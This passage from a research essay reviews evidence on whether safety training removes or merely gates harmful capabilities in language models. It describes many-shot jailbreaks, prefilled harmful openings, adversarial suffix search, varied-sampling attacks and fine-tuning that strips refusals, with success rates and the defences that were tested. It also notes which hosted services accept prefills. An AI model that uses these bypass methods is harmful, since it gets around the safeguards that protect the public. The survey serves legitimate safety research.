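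Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to their training data. Half of the attacks in it used the standard format for marking who is speaking, and half used altered formats. They say that without the altered formats, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. The attack lengths in the table may also explain the difference. Anil and colleagues tested their model on attacks up to three times as long as any it had trained on, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested theirs on lengths that the training had covered. Their flat curve up to 48 examples may just show that suppression works at the lengths covered in training. But length can't fully explain the difference, because Anil and colleagues found no flattening even at short lengths. The models and training methods also differ too much to isolate the cause.

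The Llama experiment provides some evidence of real generalization. Two of the four test sets came from sources that Ackerman and Panickssery had not used for training, and the slope disappeared on both. Oddly, it remained on new questions from one of the sources they had used. Extrapolating from that slope, they estimate that the attack would begin to work at around 256 examples, which would need about four times as much text as their setup allowed. Anil and colleagues found consistent success against Claude 2.0 at the same number, so the two papers may disagree less about very long prompts than their summaries suggest.

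A completely flat slope would show that training can change how a model responds to examples of misconduct, as well as how likely misconduct is at the start. The strong version of the gating argument, that safety training can only add a handicap, therefore looks wrong. The weaker claim that capabilities survive is unaffected, because even a flat slope would not show that training had removed a capability.

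### A mixture of behaviours

Several researchers explain these curves with Bayes' theorem. On their account, a language model is a mixture of behaviours, each with a prior weight. Safety training lowers the weight of the harmful ones. A prompt full of harmful answers is much more probable under a harmful behaviour than under a harmless one, so it counts as evidence for the former and restores its weight. (Some call these behaviours personas.)

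Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a theorem. They suppose that every sentence has a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and that the model's distribution over text can be written as

$$P \;=\; w\,P_{\text{bad}} + (1-w)\,P_{\text{good}}, \qquad w>0$$

where *w* is the weight of the badly behaved component before any prompt. They make two further assumptions. The bad component must have an average score of at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt. The two components must also remain distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad component, however long, the KL divergence between their predictions for the next sentence must on average exceed some fixed amount *d*.

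Given all this, the theorem says that for any ε > 0 there is a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{w}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. The proof builds the prompt by drawing sentences from the bad component. Each one adds at least *d*, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of that component, until it dominates. Since *w* appears only inside a logarithm, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds just 6.9/*d* sentences.

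People often cite the theorem for more than it proves. Anil and colleagues describe it as showing that a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour a model is capable of, if the model does Bayesian inference. But the theorem also needs the two assumptions about the components, and nobody has shown that a deployed model satisfies them. The first is demanding, because a harmful component that began to refuse after a stern warning would violate it. The theorem also doesn't involve capability, so a component that gave confident nonsense in reply to every dangerous question could satisfy the assumptions as long as the nonsense scored badly. The theorem therefore supports the claim that suppression has limited reach, but it doesn't show whether useful knowledge survives.

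Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components of a real model, so they used stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable, sampled text from it, and fed that text to the original model. From their fitted values, they predicted that the original would turn disagreeable after about three sentences, and it did at roughly that point. They repeated the test on the model from before safety training and estimated a *d* about five times smaller. They conjecture that training made bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so that each bad sentence in the prompt had a larger effect. If so, training also changed the components themselves, not just how heavily each is weighted.

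Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve from the same idea and fitted it to data. For two behaviours, it implies that after *n* examples

$$\frac{\text{weight of harmful behaviour}}{\text{weight of other behaviour}} \;=\; \frac{\rho_1}{\rho_0}\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{kn}$$

Here ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the prior weights, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities that each behaviour assigns to a typical example. The constant *k* measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. If safety training changes only the priors, it should change ρ₁/ρ₀ but not *p*₁, *p*₀ or *k*.

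Suppose training has set the odds at 1 to 22,000 against the harmful behaviour, and each example doubles them. The behaviour becomes more likely than not after 15 examples. If further training makes it another 22,000 times less likely, the attacker needs 29. Under this law, each such round of training adds the same number of examples to the attack, whereas under the power law, each doubling of *C* multiplies the number needed. The two laws therefore predict different amounts of protection from more training, though both imply that an attacker who keeps adding examples eventually succeeds if *K* is zero.

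The best evidence that training changes the priors comes from small models that Arora and colleagues trained from scratch on artificial text from five known sources, then fine-tuned to favour one. Modest fine-tuning strongly changed the estimated priors but barely affected what the models knew about the other four sources, and examples in the prompt could bring those sources back. More fine-tuning did damage that knowledge. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs did more damage than supervised fine-tuning, even to the source it was meant to favour. Enough training can therefore remove knowledge, and whether a real model's safety training stays below that point is an empirical question.

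To test a real model, they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and personality questions. The tuned version had lower priors for the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples the estimated weight of those behaviours approached its maximum in both versions. They conclude that instruction tuning changed the priors but not the model's knowledge of the tasks. The data cannot establish this. Across seven instruction-tuned models, the Bayesian curve fitted about as well as three alternatives, including the power law, and the researchers say they have not shown that language models are Bayesian. They also use "knowledge" to mean giving high probability to the responses in the dataset, and did not check whether the model could write a competent harmful answer of its own.

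In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted curves and also changed the supposed prior directly. They added a direction to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it more or less inclined towards traits such as narcissism, then put up to 128 examples in its prompt. This moved the whole learning curve sideways, as a change in prior should. They used the fitted model to predict how many examples it would take for the trait to win out, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual values. They had to assume that later examples count for less than earlier ones, which brings their law closer to the power law. All the personality questions were yes-or-no, so the result is about the model's inclinations, not its skills.

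### Whether the prompt teaches the behaviour

If the examples teach a model something new, many-shot jailbreaking is no evidence that anything survived safety training. The shape of the curve can't rule this out, because Bigelow and colleagues found the same kind of curve when they swapped the labels in a sentiment test, so that the model had to learn a new, arbitrary code.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, argue that the attack amounts to temporary fine-tuning on harmful data. They found that as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16, two small models' representations of a fixed harmful request moved steadily from the region of harmful prompts to the region of harmless ones. They then derived an approximate equivalence between reading the examples and training on them. The derivation assumes that the training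 steps are small and that in-context learning works like gradient descent, which is disputed.

Their own defence is hard to reconcile with a simple version of this account. Adding a single example of a refusal after the request cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.5% to 4.2%. The same example reduced it only to 42.5% in the middle of the prompt and to 58.0% at the start. If the examples acted as a sum of training steps, their order should hardly matter. It seems more likely that the model was responding to whatever came last in the prompt.

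A prompt full of compliant examples might teach a model to be willing to answer, or it might teach the model what to say. Chen and colleagues' account concerns willingness. It is compatible with gating, because one sign that an old behaviour survived is that a little fine-tuning restores it. The survival claim would be undermined only if the prompt taught the model what to say. The deception experiment is evidence against that, because its prompt contained no deceptive answers to copy. But when the examples and the request share a topic, tens of thousands of tokens of harmful answers might supply some of the content. None of these studies ran the clean test, which would be to give the same prompt to a model that had never learned the material.

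Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, report results that are harder for both readings to explain. They filled the contexts of Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens of different kinds of text, then used GPT-4o to judge the models' answers to 50 clearly harmful requests. Harmless questions and answers were about as effective as harmful ones at getting the models to comply, and often more effective on the Llama models. Even meaningless placeholder text worked. Varying the topics did not consistently help, contrary to what Anil and colleagues found, and the success rate rose, fell and rose again as the context grew. Placeholder text can't teach a model to help with harmful requests, and it is hard to see how it could be evidence for a harmful behaviour either.

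But most of these prompts also contained an instruction that pushed the model towards unsafe answers. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. So the experiments show that long contexts weaken refusals when the prompt also encourages unsafe answers, but not that filler alone works as a jailbreak. However, *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that long harmless text raises attack success on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini models, depending on where in the prompt the request appears.

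Kim and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which behaved as the Bayesian account predicts. Harmful examples made it more likely to give harmful answers, and harmless examples did not. The instruction-tuned version showed the reverse pattern. Meta's training had made it more resistant to harmful examples, but harmless ones now weakened its refusals. This is some of the better evidence that safety training has limited reach, since it protected against the known attack but not against prompts that don't look like an attack. It is less clear that the harmless examples "restored" anything. Models generally use long texts less reliably, and a tendency to refuse may simply fade along with other abilities.

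### How newer models fare

Developers now train against many-shot prompts. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta says that it fine-tuned on safe responses to prompts containing unsafe examples, and that this neutralized attacks with up to 256 examples. But many-shot attacks still worked in independent tests of the smallest Llama 3.1 model. Ackerman and Panickssery got it to insult users nearly every time with 48 examples, and Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of 63.5% on harmful requests.

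Larger models resisted the attack much better in Chen and colleagues' tests, which used a safety classifier, LlamaGuard-3, as the judge. Without any added defence, the rate of unsafe responses was 10.2% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 examples, it was 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. These figures are only a rough guide, partly because it is unclear how many examples the first two models were given. The paper lists 32, but it reports the matching figure for a Qwen model as a 32-example result in one place and a 256-example result in another. It also gives no rates for the same requests without examples, so some of the unsafe responses may have nothing to do with the attack.

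Still, this contrasts with 2024, when Anil and colleagues found that larger models were easier to attack in this way. Better training seems to have more than made up for faster in-context learning. But the protection was narrow. On another set of requests, GPT-4o answered 10.1% under the many-shot attack but 100% when the attacker escalated gradually over several turns. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 10.2% and 88.9%.

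The newest models appear less uneven. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested leading models for universal jailbreaks, defined as techniques that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The leaderboard doesn't report results for many-shot prompts separately, so it can't show whether adding examples no longer makes the two resistant models more likely to comply, or whether they now start out so resistant that no tested prompt had enough examples.

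## Safety training concentrated in the first few output tokens

Translated and many-shot attacks change the prompt, but safety training can also leave gaps within the response. Because a model writes one token at a time, training could make it very likely to begin with a refusal while hardly changing what it would write after any other beginning. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) named this shallow safety alignment, meaning safety training that changes a base model's output probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of a response. If real safety training works like this, the gate on a harmful capability depends largely on whether the response has begun as a refusal.

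Qi and colleagues compared two small open-weight base models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, with their safety-trained versions. They tested the models mainly on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was harmful.

### Base models given a refusal opening

The trained models refused in stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the trained Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". To measure the effect of these words alone, Qi and colleagues put them at the start of the base models' responses and let the models continue. The table gives the share of instructions that got a harmful answer.

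| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These base models had no safety training. They had presumably learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by declining rarely goes on to help. Safety training can therefore produce refusals by making only a few opening words more likely and relying on the base model's existing abilities for the rest.

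The existence of a shortcut doesn't show that training used it, and one result from the same experiment hints that training did a little more. When their responses began with "I cannot", the base Llama still gave harmful answers to 16.4% of the instructions, and the trained Llama gave none. Since the openings were the same, the difference must come from what the models wrote afterwards.

### Measuring where the models differ

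To see where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers that both versions could read. They got one for each HEx-PHI instruction from a jailbroken copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then ran the base and trained models through the same answer and compared their predictions for the next token at every position. For an instruction *x* and a harmful answer *y*, the KL divergence at position *k* is

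$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

where *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary and *y*<sub><*k*</sub> is the part of the answer before position *k*. The divergence is zero if the two models make the same prediction. Suppose the base model gives a refusing token a probability of 5% and the trained model gives it 96%, while the other tokens keep their relative odds. The divergence is then about 2.7.

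In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model predicted its next words much as the base model did. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar curve for the newer Llama 3.1 8B, with divergence falling from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

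### Opening and continuation

One can write the probability of a harmful answer *h* as the probability of its first *k* tokens times the probability of the rest, given those tokens:

$$P(h\mid x)\;=\;P(h_{\le k}\mid x)\;\times\;P(h_{>k}\mid x,\,h_{\le k})$$

Training can make harmful answers rare just by making compliant openings rare. Suppose a model opens compliantly 1% of the time and, when it does, continues to a harmful answer 90% of the time. The chance that a single sample is harmful is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%. Over 100 independent samples, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.991<sup>100</sup>, or about 60%. If someone forces the compliant opening, the chance that a single sample is harmful rises to 90%.

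| Invented model | Compliant opening | Continuation | One sample | 100 samples | Opening forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 60% | 90% |
| Shallow, with more training of the opening | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 9% | 90% |
| Deeper | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 2% | 2% |

All three models would score below 1% on a safety test that draws one answer per request. Further training on the opening tokens helps against repeated sampling but not against an attacker who controls those tokens.

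Qi and colleagues explain several known attacks this way. One attack samples many answers under varied settings, which gives the model many chances to begin unusually. It got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI instructions, compared with 1.5% without an attack. Another attack automatically searches for a string that makes a compliant opening likely when added to the request. The search typically targets only the opening, yet full harmful answers often follow. This attack succeeded on 36.5% of HEx-PHI and 65.6% of AdvBench.

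Shallow alignment is a plausible explanation for both attacks, but neither one affects only the first few output tokens. Unusual sampling settings affect every token of the answer, and a string added to the prompt stays in the context while the model writes the rest. Qi and colleagues themselves say that shallow alignment doesn't explain every vulnerability.

### Fine-tuning attacks and a way to resist them

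Fine-tuning can also remove refusals quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers on the HEx-PHI benchmark rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps (updates to the weights), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens of the harmful answers had the highest loss and the largest gradients, because the model had given them low probability. The fine-tuned model also came to differ most from the original on those tokens.

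This fine-tuning result is some of the paper's better evidence that capabilities survive safety training, because relearning speed is one way to tell whether a capability was removed. Six updates on 100 examples can hardly have taught a model how to answer 330 other requests in 11 categories, so most of the content of its answers must have come from earlier training. The main weakness is that GPT-4 rated whether the answers were harmful, not whether they were competent.

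If the opening tokens carry most of the refusal behaviour, protecting them should protect the refusals. To test this, Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning objective so that the usual gradient for the token at position *t* is multiplied by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma(\beta_t\,\Delta_t),\qquad \Delta_t=\log\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\theta}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

π<sub>θ</sub> is the model during fine-tuning, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning starts from the original model, so Δ is initially zero and the weight is 1. As fine-tuning makes a token more likely than it was in the original model, Δ turns negative and the weight shrinks, faster where β is larger. β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all the others. When a token has become about 20 times more likely (Δ = −3), the weight is about 0.005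 if β is 2 but still 0.85 if β is 0.1. The objective therefore keeps the probabilities of the second to fifth tokens close to their original values and lets those of later tokens change almost freely.

After ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful examples, Llama gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time and Gemma 81.6%. With the constraint, the rates were 4.6% and 1.9%, and they stayed below 11% against two other fine-tuning attacks. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too. Training Llama to summarise dialogues raised its rate of harmful answers to 23.4%, but only to 3.2% with the constraint. The constraint slightly reduced the gain in summarising, with a score of 50.1 instead of 51.7. The loss was larger on grade-school arithmetic, with 37.4% accuracy instead of 41.7%.

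When the model was fine-tuned on harmful examples, the later parts of the harmful answers still supplied a training signal, but the model refused anyway. This is good evidence that the opening of a response controls whether these models refuse. The constraint suits a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers, because anyone who holds the weights can leave it out. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) develops the same idea but chooses which tokens to protect by how much their probabilities differ between a base model and its safety-trained version.

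### Training on recoveries from a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues then tried to make the alignment deeper. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat further using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse from its first word as usual. The other half, it first received between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to stop and refuse from there. They mixed in the model's own answers to harmless instructions to keep its other behaviour the same.

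| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens forced | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatic search, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Automatic search, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

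The model and the general method of supervised fine-tuning stayed the same. The new data showed the model what to do after a bad start, and a few hundred requests were enough. The original weakness therefore reflects gaps in Meta's safety data rather than a fixed limit on what safety training can do.

The table gives mixed evidence for the gating argument. The upper half supports the view that safety training has limited reach, since the model refused after forced openings once its training included them, and every tested length was within the trained range. The lower half shows some generalisation, because the extra training also helped against the automatic search and the unusual sampling settings, which it had not included. On HEx-PHI, however, about half of the search's previously successful attacks still worked.

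Scores on standard tests barely changed. MMLU accuracy went from 46.3% to 46.6%, and the model's win rate on open-ended instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data still undid the refusals, so the deeper training seems to have extended refusal behavior further into the response without removing the model's harmful capabilities.

### Why training stops near the start

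Qi and colleagues attribute shallow alignment partly to the example refusals used in training, because the people who write them have no reason to write a response that starts by helping and then refuses. A related cause applies to reinforcement learning, which scores responses that the model itself produces. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no feedback on what to do after one.

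Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a third cause, which would apply even to the later words of an ordinary refusal. Language models tend to carry on in the direction that the text has already taken, and Lyu and colleagues call this autoregressive consistency. Their formal assumption is that for any small ε there is a position *t<sub>c</sub>* after which the base model is nearly certain of each next token in the safety data:

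$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,\,y_{\le t})>1-\epsilon\qquad\text{for all } t>t_c$$

A model learns little from a token that it already expects. Supervised fine-tuning raises the correct token's score in proportion to one minus its current probability. If the base model gives "cannot" a 5% chance, that factor is 0.95. If it gives a word near the end of the refusal a 99% chance, the factor is 0.01. The first words of the refusal therefore dominate the update, because the base model can already predict the rest once the refusal has started.

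Lyu and colleagues use this to prove a theorem about gradient descent. It covers both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. After *K* updates, the model's predictions at positions beyond *t<sub>c</sub>* differ from the base model's by at most a chosen amount ε<sub>2</sub>. The proof first bounds how much one update can change a confident prediction. It then shows that the prediction stays nearly as confident afterwards, so the same kind of bound applies to the next update.

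The theorem also requires that the predictions respond smoothly to changes in the weights and that the step size η be no larger than

$$\eta\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon+\epsilon_2}-\sqrt{\epsilon}}{\alpha K G}$$

where *G* is an upper limit on the size of the gradient and α reflects how sensitive the late predictions are to the weights. Multiplying both sides by *KG* shows what this means. It caps the total distance that the weights can travel during training, and the cap shrinks with the change one is willing to allow. Much of the conclusion is thus built into the conditions, since weights that hardly move will hardly change any prediction. Consistency makes the cap looser. For an allowed change of 0.01, it is about 14 times higher when ε is close to zero than when ε is 0.5. Lyu and colleagues also take it as given that training does change the first tokens.

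The assumption is much too strong for real text. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the actual next token in harmful answers and refusals, and found that the averages rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They reasonably treat values of around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, and say the result supports a softer version of the assumption. But at ε = 0.5, every probability distribution satisfies their central inequality, so it rules nothing out. The argument explains well why early tokens should change more than late ones, but it doesn't prove that late tokens stayed the same in any actual model.

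Bach and colleagues argue instead that the gradient weakens with position because later tokens depend on longer chains of earlier text and affect fewer subsequent predictions. As a general claim about this kind of training, that is hard to reconcile with pretraining, which uses the same token-by-token loss and still teaches models to predict the thousandth token of a document very well. The explanation must involve something particular to refusals, and the predictability of their later words is a better candidate.

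### Whether the objective rules out deeper alignment

Young (2026) goes further in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, arguing that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment however well one optimises them. Young tracks the expected harm of a response as the model writes it. Each token may raise or lower the expected harm, and the average squared change at a position measures how much the token there affects it. Young proves that if the first *k* tokens determine how harmful the whole response will be, later positions contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm.

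The formula for ideal reinforcement learning that Korbak and colleagues derived leads to the same place. If the reward depends only on the opening, the formula's reward factor is the same for every continuation of a given opening and cancels, leaving

$$\pi^*(y_{>k}\mid x,\,y_{\le k})\;=\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>k}\mid x,\,y_{\le k})$$

Under that condition, even perfect training leaves the continuation unchanged. But a reward model normally reads the whole response, and it should prefer a response that starts to comply and then refuses over one that keeps complying. If it does, the factors no longer cancel, and the ideal model would be more likely to recover than the reference model. The main obstacle is lack of practice, because a model that opens compliantly in one sample out of 10,000 can practice recovering only in that sample.

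Another gap between Young's theorem and real models is that Young analyzes the trained model as if each position had its own parameters. A real language model uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first token can change its predictions for the fiftieth.

Young proposes penalizing the model whenever it fails to turn back towards safety after a harmful opening. In the ideal case, this adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovering. If the penalty added 5 to the log-odds, a model with a 1% chance of turning back at some point would have a 60% chance instead. The recovery examples that Qi and colleagues used have much the same effect through training data.

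Other training methods have also affected later tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety before answering, reports divergence that stays high throughout the response on safety data and very low on general data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe response became, on a logarithmic scale, which shows the direction of the change as well as its size. Staged training raised the average between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. The 3.3 means that even the baseline training had made a typical unsafe token in that range about 27 times less likely, so shallowness seems to be a matter of degree and to depend on the training method.

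### Refusals that turn back into answers

If a model continues a refusal to stay consistent with what it has already written, it should also continue a harmful passage wherever one appears. Lyu and colleagues tested this by forcing a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal and letting the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and the safety-trained Gemma-2-9B then produced harmful answers in more than 75% of cases, although they had already been refusing for many tokens.

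This result fits poorly with the view that safety depends only on the first few tokens, since here those tokens were a refusal. It fits equally poorly with the idea that a model will keep refusing once it has started. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) models refusal as an absorbing state, meaning one the model never leaves after entering, and treats this as the goal of safety training. The tested models were far from meeting that goal. They seem to have followed the most recent text, as models also did in Chen and colleagues' many-shot tests.

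Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful openings, as Qi and colleagues had done, reduced the success rate of this attack to between 18% and 34%, depending on the length of the harmful passage. Lyu and colleagues then trained the model to recover from harmful passages placed throughout a refusal. For each example, they chose the position where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. This reduced the rate to below 6%. Protection was again strongest in situations the training had covered, though some of it carried over to others.

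### What a small divergence leaves open

The drop in divergence at later tokens shows that, given a harmful answer in progress, the trained model predicts the next word much as the base model would. It doesn't show that harmful capabilities survived safety training intact, because two models that know nothing about chemistry would also agree closely on how a chemistry answer continues, and both would write worthless answers. The harmful text in these measurements also came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the supplied answer already contained much of the relevant knowledge. Testing whether a model can write a competent continuation of its own requires letting it write one and checking the result.

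The measurement also averages over many answers at each position, and most words in an answer carry no dangerous information. Suppose a 200-token answer depends on five technical details, and training has changed the model's predictions for only those five, by a divergence of 4 each. Averaged over the answer, that adds only 0.1 per token, which would be easy to miss on the graph. A low average therefore can't rule out this kind of change, though it is unlikely in refusal training, which normally contains no technical details for the model to unlearn.

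Some of the early peak may have little to do with safety. The first words of an answer set its tone and format, so almost any fine-tuning will change them, while later words are constrained by what came before. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues, which found that the differences between fine-tuned and base models shrink as a response gets longer. Bach and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones by counting tokens that the base model favoured more than the trained model did. The count fell from about 45 to 35 on the harmful requests and from about 30 to 25 on the harmless ones. Most of these tokens were punctuation and formatting. The comparison paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a trained Llama 3 model, so part of the difference may come from the change of release.

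Safety training changes each early token more, but later tokens could still account for most of the total change because their divergence is low, not zero. If it stayed at 0.5 through a 300-token answer, the last 290 tokens would add up to 145, while the first ten would add up to at most 18, at the peak value of 1.8 each.

The later changes are small but appear to point towards refusal. Bach and colleagues amplified them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by comparing its score for each token with the base model's as it wrote, and lowering the scores of tokens the base model preferred, in proportion to the gap. With four harmful tokens forced at the start, the attack success rate dropped from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most benchmark scores moved by no more than a point or two. The method would have had nothing to amplify if safety training had changed only the opening tokens. However, it raised the divergence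 from the base model to between 6 and 10, which is very large, so some of the drop could reflect damaged text instead of clean refusals. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* reported a comparable effect from amplifying the change in a model's weights. Both results fit a weak general disposition to refuse better than a gate that covers only the first few words.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that signs of harm in a model's internal activations become easier to read as a harmful response goes on. Unchanged predictions therefore don't mean that the model fails to detect harm in what it is writing.

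The divergence curve and the fine-tuning results together make it likely that safety training left these small models' harmful knowledge mostly unchanged. The curve is much better evidence of where in the output refusals operate than of how good the models' answers would be without them.

### Putting the early decision to use

Most of this work treats early concentration as a defect. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can use it. If a few early tokens determine the rest of the response, they are the best place to put a safety decision. In the paper's method, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the right decision at the end of a conversation. In one version, a simple rule checks the decision against the conversation's known label, so training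 doesn't need a judge to assess the reply.

Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B this way and tested them on attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. With the rule-based reward, the average share of safe responses rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen. They describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, which seems generous because refusals on one set of harmless requests that look dangerous rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen.

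They overwrote the decision in 104 attack conversations to check that it controls the reply. When they forced a decision to refuse, even models given only the instructions, without the new training, replied safely every time. This repeats the refusal-opening experiment with a label in place of a stock phrase. When they forced a decision to comply, safety collapsed in the models without the new training, but the trained models remained far safer. The training had therefore changed the replies as well as the label in front of them.

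Random sampling provided a natural version of the same test. The untrained Llama rarely chose "comply" on a harmful request, but when it did, about two thirds of its replies were harmful, compared with practically none when it chose "refuse". After training, the models almost never chose "comply". This closes off the repeated-sampling attack by shrinking the first factor in the product, the probability of choosing to comply.

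Ma and colleagues also present a divergence curve that peaks near the decision, but this is weaker evidence than the forced decisions. They measured the curve on replies that the original model wrote without the new format, so those replies contain no decision. The decision position marked on the graph comes from different text.

Their defence assumes that an attacker controls only the user's messages. To test it without that assumption, they forced the model to decide to refuse and then added the beginning of a harmful reply. A handful of tokens from the harmful reply removed most of the safety of models trained without the defence. The Llama model trained with it held up well at first and weakened gradually as the forced text grew, while the Qwen model trained with it ended up little better than the one trained without it.

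## Responses whose opening is supplied to the model

A chat model processes a conversation as a single text with markers that show who is speaking, and it starts writing after the marker that opens its own turn. Prefilling a response means putting words after that marker, and the model continues from them much as it would from words it had generated itself.

When the opening is prefilled, the result depends entirely on how the model continues. A full harmful answer would favour the gating hypothesis, while a refusal partway through would favour a general disposition to refuse.

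### Ordinary uses, and who can supply an opening

Most prefills are not attacks. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, written for earlier models, recommended them for fixing the output format, skipping introductory remarks and keeping a model in character during role-play. Anthropic's later list of common uses includes resuming an interrupted answer and getting around unnecessary refusals. So developers were already using prefills to get past safety training, though only where they thought it was too restrictive.

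Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can supply a prefill. For hosted models, whether users can do so depends on the company that runs the service. Kien Do of the security firm TrendAI found that OpenAI's own service and Amazon's Bedrock rejected requests that ended with an assistant message, while Microsoft's Azure accepted them for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Google's Vertex AI accepted them for some models but not others.

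OpenAI disables prefill for safety reasons. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a company engineer wrote that prefill is so effective that "it gets around some of our policy/safety training". Ted Sanders, also of OpenAI, urged Anthropic to disable it too, in a comment collected in *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*. As far as he knew, no model defended against it perfectly. Someone evidently from Anthropic replied that the company allowed prefill partly because it thought its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers, were robust to it.

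Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature. From the Claude 4.6 models on, a request that ends with a partial answer returns an error. Anthropic's stated reason, in *Prompting best practices*, is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses unnecessary, and it doesn't mention attacks. Even before the withdrawal, customers could not combine prefills with extended thinking, in which Claude reasons at length before answering. They can still insert assistant messages earlier in a conversation. DeepSeek still offers prefills as a test feature, even for the model's reasoning, and Huawei Cloud still supported them in August 2026 for purposes such as completing code and drafting emails.

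These restrictions change what customers can send but don't change the model. Outsiders can't run this test on the newest Claude models through Anthropic's own service, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models.

### Fifty open-weight models

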